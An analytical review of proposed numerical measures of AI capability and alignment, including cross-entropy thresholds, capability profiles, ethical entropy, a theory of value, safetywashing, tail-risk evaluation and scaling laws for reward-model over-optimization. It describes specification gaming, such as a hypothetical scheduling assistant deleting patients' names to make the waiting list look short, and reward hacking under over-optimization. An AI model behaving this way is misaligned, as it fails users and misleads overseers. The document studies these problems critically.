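In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using an information measure for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends comparing models by their cross-entropy, a model's average surprise at each successive piece of a text it has not seen before. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity. On OpenAI's own computer code, cross-entropy fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki says a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain value until they can monitor their models better.

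Unlike the Epoch index, cross-entropy has an operational meaning, which is the length to which the model could compress the text. But Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The link between cross-entropy and mathematical ability is therefore an observation about past models, like the link between the index and time horizons.

He acknowledges that the lower limit is also unknown. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the text plus the relative entropy between the text and the model's predictions, and only the second part can shrink. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of that part if the entropy of the code is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

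Comparing models from different laboratories is harder still, because laboratories divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one model has a cross-entropy of 1 for each piece of four characters, and another has 1.2 for each piece of five. The first looks better, but the second is slightly better per character, at 0.24 against 0.25. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model directly, at 0.819, only because it used OpenAI's text and method of dividing it.

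The strongest objection to cross-entropy as a complete measure of capability comes from OpenAI's own chart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A change in how OpenAI divided text may have distorted the comparison. But in a shorter part of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Ho and colleagues' capability score rose from 1.60 to 2.65. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason step by step before they answer, which, as Pachocki notes, does not lower cross-entropy. A limit based on cross-entropy alone would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* still considers it a useful way to follow one part of development, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

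### Profiles

Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting several numbers. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. They took ten broad abilities from the theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and scored each out of 10. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 in total and GPT-5 scored 57.

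The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so it could solve a hard problem but not remember it in the next conversation. That failure lowers the total by only 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would be impaired by a kind of amnesia. Weighting the parts equally and adding them up are choices, like an ecologist's choice of order for a diversity measure. With a geometric mean, which is zero if any part is zero, GPT-5's total would be 0.

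Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed a different kind of profile in the same year. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it takes, and had a language model rate more than 16,000 questions on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. Their predictions were better than those based on the questions' wording, especially on benchmarks left out of the fit.

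These scales have an advantage over the Epoch index because a question that requires level 4 reasoning will still require it when better models arrive. On the index, a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends on which models have taken it, so the estimates change as results come in. Astra's score, for example, went from 166 in September to 169 in November. However, the ratings on these scales depend on how a language model applied the written descriptions, and on the choice of which 18 demands to include. Profiles can also cross, as they do for habitats, and a buyer then has to decide which abilities matter.

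### What one index is good for

The main argument for a single index is that individual benchmarks saturate. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years, after which every new model scores close to the maximum. Very hard benchmarks, in turn, can't distinguish early models. GPT-2 was far more capable than its predecessor, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Only a scale that connects easy tests to hard ones can cover the whole period. A profile needs such a scale too, because each of its parts saturates in the same way.

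A long record makes forecasting possible. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Because Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark, a forecaster can convert a predicted index value into expected benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues deliberately extrapolated the trend from just before the change in method in September 2024, yet their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low.

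The data support other uses less well. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, but their estimates for different families of models range from 1 to 50. They also tested whether the index could quickly detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time.

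Fable 5.2 is the first real case since that test was published. It scores 24 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI released 15 months earlier, a rise of about 19 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but treat it as a single data point. The simulations produced many false alarms, so this caution is justified until several more models confirm the rise.

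## Alignment and safety: measures modelled on entropy

A model's capability does not determine how it will use its abilities. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and safe if it does not cause serious harm. Developers report many separate tests of each property. A single number would make it much easier to compare models or set a legal limit.

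Two recent preprints propose numerical measures of alignment modelled on Shannon's theory. Each has a single author and neither represents a wider school, so they don't give a picture of the field, but they are suitable test cases because both give explicit formulas that a reader can check.

### Ethical entropy

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, claims that an AI system drifts away from its intended goals unless somebody keeps correcting it, much as an isolated gas spreads out under the second law of thermodynamics. Fadli describes an agent by the probability p that it pursues each of several possible goals, and defines its ethical entropy as

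S = -Σ p ln p.

This is Shannon entropy in nats. Fadli presents it as a measure of how far an agent has diverged from its intended goals, but the formula does not specify which goal is intended. Suppose a hospital wants a scheduling assistant to shorten patients' waits, and the only other goal the assistant might pursue is to make the waiting list look short by deleting names.

| Probability of the intended goal | Ethical entropy in nats | Surprise of the intended goal in nats |
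|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 90 per cent | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| 50 per cent | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 per cent | 0.325 | 2.303 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |

An assistant that is certain to delete names has the same ethical entropy as a perfectly aligned one, and a lower entropy than one that is 90 per cent likely to do its job. If engineers gradually repair the first assistant, its entropy must rise before it falls. Fadli notes that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the agent's single goal is the intended one, but a measure of alignment needs to establish whether it is.

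The last column shows a simple fix, which is to measure the surprise of the intended goal. This equals the relative entropy between a perfectly aligned agent and the actual one, and it ranks the five assistants correctly. However, someone has to specify the intended goal to calculate it, and Fadli's theorem is about the measure in the other column.

The theorem states that ethical entropy never falls without corrective work, which Fadli calls alignment work. Entropy rises through random noise in training and through specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole in its instructions, such as deleting names. But an assistant that settles on this loophole becomes more certain of one goal, so its entropy falls as its behaviour gets worse.

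Fadli's evidence is a simulation of the theory's equation, in which noise and gaming raise the entropy and alignment work lowers it. The settings are meant to resemble a language model with 7 billion parameters, but the simulation contains no language model. Entropy rose from 0.32 nats to an average of 1.69 (standard deviation 1.08) in 20 runs without alignment work, and fell to zero in 20 runs with plenty of it.

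In Fadli's simulation, noise alone raised the entropy by 0.80 nats, gaming alone raised it by 0.57, and both together raised it by 1.37, exactly the sum. Fadli suggests that the two sources reinforce each other, since their combined effect is larger than either one alone. But the theory simply adds the two effects, so the simulation only reproduces an assumption built into it.

The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Fadli gives a t-statistic of -14.2 for the difference between the two groups, but with 20 runs per group and the stated means and standard deviations, its magnitude should be about 7.0. A value of 14.2 would require standard deviations half as large or four times as many runs. The difference is significant either way, but running a simulation more times can make any real difference as significant as desired.

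### Ethical entropy in language models

A month later, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) applied the measure to real models. Fadli trained a classifier to sort responses under five labels: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and off topic. Four pairs of models then answered 100 prompts, 100 times each. Across the pairs, entropy averaged 0.70 nats for the less aligned model and 0.12 nats for the more aligned one.

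These labels reflect what the developers intended, but entropy discards that information. Suppose a model receives a borderline request, helps appropriately half the time and refuses appropriately the other half. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, almost the same as the average for the less aligned models. A model that always gives harmful help has an entropy of zero. The share of bad responses, which the classifier had already counted, would distinguish the two models. Mutual information had the same weakness in the tone experiments, where shuffling the names of the answers left it unchanged.

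Fadli also reports that the less aligned models drift by about 0.013 nats per step in a simulated 1,000-step interaction. That would add up to 13 nats, but the entropy of five labels cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. At the reported rate, a model starting from zero would reach that limit after 124 steps. According to the methods section, Fadli assumed a constant rate of drift for these models. In one of the case studies, a conversational model's entropy rose by 0.36 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 per step, which is 18 times slower than the 0.013 reported for the simulation.

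The proposed alarm for deployed models would go off constantly. It samples 50 responses to each new prompt and triggers retraining if the entropy differs by more than 0.001 nats from that of the previous prompt. If all 50 responses to one prompt have the same label, but only 49 of the 50 responses to the next prompt do, the entropy changes by 0.098 nats.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a similar law, in which the disorder of a system of AI agents grows exponentially, whereas Fadli assumes a constant rate. A physicist can settle a dispute about the entropy of a gas by measuring heat and temperature. Researchers have no comparable way to decide between these two laws, because neither converts its entropy into anything they measure independently.

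### A theory of value

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, follows Shannon's method more closely. Shannon set meaning aside, and Qian sets aside morality, price and psychology. What remains is value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource, such as money or computing time, into progress towards its goal. If the agent gives an amount e of the resource to each of several tasks, and k is the importance of the task, the value is

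V = Σ k ln e.

The logarithm comes mainly from an axiom that changing the unit of the resource must add the same constant to the value of every allocation. An agent with two tasks of importance 3 and 1 should therefore spend three quarters of its resource on the first. The axioms also require diminishing returns, so the theory excludes all-or-nothing goals, as Qian acknowledges. For example, it doesn't cover an agent that needs ten units to finish a bridge and gains nothing from nine.

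When the agent reinvests what it gains, observing a signal Y about the state of the world X can raise its growth rate by at most the mutual information I(X;Y). This is the result behind the gambler whose wealth grew by 0.919 doublings a bet. John Kelly published the basic theorem in 1956, and Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved the bound for investment in 1988. Qian credits all three and claims only to have unified their work with other theories. In doing so, Qian extends the result from money to any scarce resource and adds a price at which agents with different goals can trade, as well as an account of how goals drift in a population of agents.

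Qian fixed the predictions and the criteria for success before testing the bound on ten language models with up to 8 billion parameters. On one part of each test, Qian counted how often each answer occurred with each correct category. On another part, Qian calculated how fast a gambler's wealth would have grown by betting with those counts and the model's answers. This growth rate rose with mutual information, with a slope of 0.935 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.915 to 0.954). When Qian added reasoning, programming and multi-step tasks, the slope was 0.953 (0.925 to 0.979).

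Both intervals exclude 0, which was the criterion. They also exclude 1, the slope if growth equalled mutual information, as expected, because a gambler who learns the odds from a limited sample will lose a little. No agent in the experiment reinvested anything. The gambler's growth was calculated, and the larger weakness is that this calculation is itself an estimate of mutual information, made on fresh data. The experiment therefore shows mainly that a model makes similar mistakes on two parts of the same test.

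Qian is open about failures. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the growth rates of several agents observing the same world cannot add up to more than the world's entropy. An outside reviewer found a counterexample. If two gamblers both know in advance how a fair coin will land, each doubles their money at every toss, which makes 2 bits of growth from a coin with an entropy of 1 bit. Qian withdrew the bound and kept a weaker one for agents who pool their money and their information. (One sentence near the end of the paper still reports that the agents obeyed the old bound.)

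A second law concerned the goals of a population of agents. Agents whose goals bring in more resources gain influence, while a supervisor pulls every agent back towards a target. Qian derived that the population should settle at a distance from the target proportional to the variety of goals and to the pull of the rewards, and inversely proportional to the strength of the supervisor's control. Doubling the control should therefore halve the distance.

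Qian tested this on a population of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. In all 72 runs, the agents' goals converged until their variety fell below the minimum set in advance for a valid test. Changing the rewards or the control then either made the population jump from one goal to another or had no effect, whereas the formula predicts a gradual shift. Small models had already failed to meet the formula's conditions for other reasons. Qian concluded that there was no known domain where the law applies and kept it only as mathematics.

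In the same experiment, the theory's predictions about agents that bet against one another were more accurate. Two signals together determined a binary outcome, but neither was useful alone. Agents gained about 0.62 nats by combining them, compared with the 0.69 the theory predicted. This is a success for the theory, although nobody has replicated it independently, and it concerns information rather than goals.

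The difference matters most in what Qian calls the Second Law of Value,

G = D(q||r) - D(q||p),

where G is the growth rate, q is the true distribution of outcomes, p is what the agent believes and r is the prevailing expectation. Qian calls the last term dissipation and identifies it with misalignment. But D(q||p) measures false belief. Suppose a treatment cures nine patients in ten. A well-meaning doctor who thinks it works half of the time wastes 0.531 bit per patient. A swindler who knows that nine in ten of the people he approaches will pay up has p equal to q and wastes nothing.

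Qian's own theory explains why the term cannot cover goals. An agent can learn correct beliefs from the world, but the world does not determine which goals are correct. In the part of the theory that deals with goals, someone has to specify the target by hand.

### Why behaviour does not determine goals

Applying either theory requires knowing what an agent wants. Fadli suggests inferring this from behaviour, but in 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine it. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, possibly badly.

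Suppose a chess program keeps leaving its queen where the opponent can take it. The program may want to win and plan badly, want to lose and plan well, or want nothing and follow a fixed list of moves. Watching more games does not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit the program's moves in every possible position.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour, much as Legg and Hutter favoured simplicity when they weighted environments, does not help either. Describing the agent as a perfect planner that wants exactly what it does takes little more than describing the behaviour itself, and so does describing it as a perfectly perverse planner with the opposite wants. The Kolmogorov complexity of these empty explanations is within a small constant of the lowest possible. The explanation that most people would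 accept for a human being, with real wants and particular human weaknesses, is probably longer.

People infer one another's goals fairly well by assuming that others make roughly the mistakes they would make themselves, so the proof does not make the task hopeless. Nobody knows whether that assumption works for a language model. Researchers can study a model's internals as well as its behaviour, but they then have to decide which internal pattern counts as a goal. Two researchers with different assumptions could therefore calculate different ethical entropies from the same transcripts.

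### Benchmarks that track capability

Most developers test a model's conduct rather than its goals, for example by asking it for dangerous instructions. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for dozens of language models and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks ranked the models in largely the same order as the capability score, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

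Some of the fall in ethical entropy from 0.70 to 0.12 nats may have come from greater capability. Half of Fadli's prompts came from TruthfulQA. The untuned versions of Claude and Gemini were not public, so Fadli used older models in their place. For example, Fadli compared Gemini 1.0 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still be valid, since a model that understands its instructions better may do less harm, but it adds little to what a capability index already provides. Other aspects of safety get worse as capability rises. More capable models usually know more about dangerous subjects, so they do worse on tests of hazardous knowledge. A single safety score would have to combine such results, and its trend over time could depend on how they were weighted.

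A carefully designed test can measure honesty separately from accuracy. In 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK, a test of honesty in which testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

### Rare disasters and averages

An average over many responses can also hide the few that matter most. If an agent behaves well 9,999 times in 10,000 and does something disastrous once, its ethical entropy is about 0.001 nats.

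In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes judging an agent by the whole distribution of outcomes its decisions lead to. The paper is another single-author preprint, though its tools are standard in finance and engineering. An evaluator simulates the agent in many possible situations and calculates the average benefit, the probability of breaking a rule and the average loss in the worst share of cases. The evaluator rejects agents that exceed a limit on either of the last two measures and compares the rest by average benefit.

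Suppose one trading agent earns £10 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses £1,000 on the remaining day, while another earns £8 every day. The first earns more on average, £8.99 a day against £8. But over its worst 1 per cent of days it loses an average of £91 a day, so a rule that allows no average loss over those days would exclude it. If the rule covered the worst 20 per cent of days instead, the first agent would pass, because it would gain an average of £4.95 a day over them.

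Somebody has to choose that percentage, just as anyone assessing a secret key has to decide how many guesses the attacker gets. Duffey sensibly leaves the limits to the institution that uses the agent. Estimating the tail is harder. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of situation that the simulation includes.

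### Safety in use

Aircraft and car engineers would object to calling any of these numbers a measure of safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers confuse safety with meeting a specification, when a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people.

Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reaches the correct lane by cutting in front of others meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement. Khlaaf considers alignment a system requirement.

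Risk in this tradition combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and both depend on where people use the system. A language model that is harmless when suggesting names for a cat may be dangerous when suggesting doses of insulin. Khlaaf therefore recommends that developers first describe the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and then assess the risks within those conditions. Developers of general-purpose models have usually set no such conditions, which in Khlaaf's view makes it intractable to assess the models' overall safety.

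This argument rules out a full-coverage measure of safety that depends on the model alone, but testing models is still useful. A model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent is a problem in almost any setting, and its developer can discover this before anyone decides how to use the model.

### How far a model can move from its starting point

One information measure is useful in alignment, but for a much narrower question. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, after a certain point the language model's answers get worse even as its score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

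In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for a way to predict that point. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one.

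They measured the amount of optimization by K, the relative entropy between the optimized model's answers and the starting model's. The simplest method of optimization is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model likes best, for which

K = ln n - (n-1)/n.

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a K of 5.9 nats. With d standing for √K, the true reward closely followed

R = d(α - βd),

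where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the true reward rises to 1.25 at a K of 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25.

Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, or 10 nats, and the formula held. Few of the other proposals about AI have passed such a test. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the true reward followed a slightly different curve, d(α - β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward.

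Gao and colleagues recommend using relative entropy, K, to track optimization within one method, but warn against using it to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger K than picking the best of n answers to reach the same reward, so equal values of K do not mean equal amounts of optimization. Training could also change a model's choice of greeting, which would raise K without affecting the reward. A K of zero is not a sign of safety either, because it means only that the model still behaves like the one the developer started with.

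Many developers penalize relative entropy during training to try to prevent over-optimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t² when t is large, and all such scores are mistakes. An answer then scores above a million once in a trillion tries. A new model that gives such answers once in 10,000 tries raises its average score by at least 100 without giving better answers, and its relative entropy from the starting model is only about 0.002 nats.

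If scores followed a normal distribution instead, the same K could raise the average by at most 0.06 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty improves true quality without limit. The decline Gao and colleagues observed is evidence that real errors do not meet both conditions.

The tails look light so far. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models were mostly close to a normal distribution. They also searched for answers with extreme scores. A model that gave the highest-scoring answer they found 1 per cent of the time would have a K of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so this strategy is not worthwhile. Future reward models may behave differently, but a developer can prevent this kind of failure by capping the reward.

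The newest result adds the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers can improve its average true reward by no more than

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

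The formula resembles the one for choosing the best of several random candidates. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to choose among e^K candidates. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so the smaller of e^K and 2M sets the limit.

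Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit. With M comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them. Choosing the best relevant answer within the budget then comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and the amount of relevant data are large. The bound works like a converse in information theory, since it holds for every way of using the comparisons, whatever errors the reward model makes.

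More data helps only a little. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The best budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so multiplying M by a thousand raises it by only about 7 nats.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest of the models trained on its choices, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest true reward, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M accounted for 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than the square-root curve when the choices contained random errors. The square-root curve had a clearer advantage for the two larger models. They have not yet tested the law on people's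 preferences.
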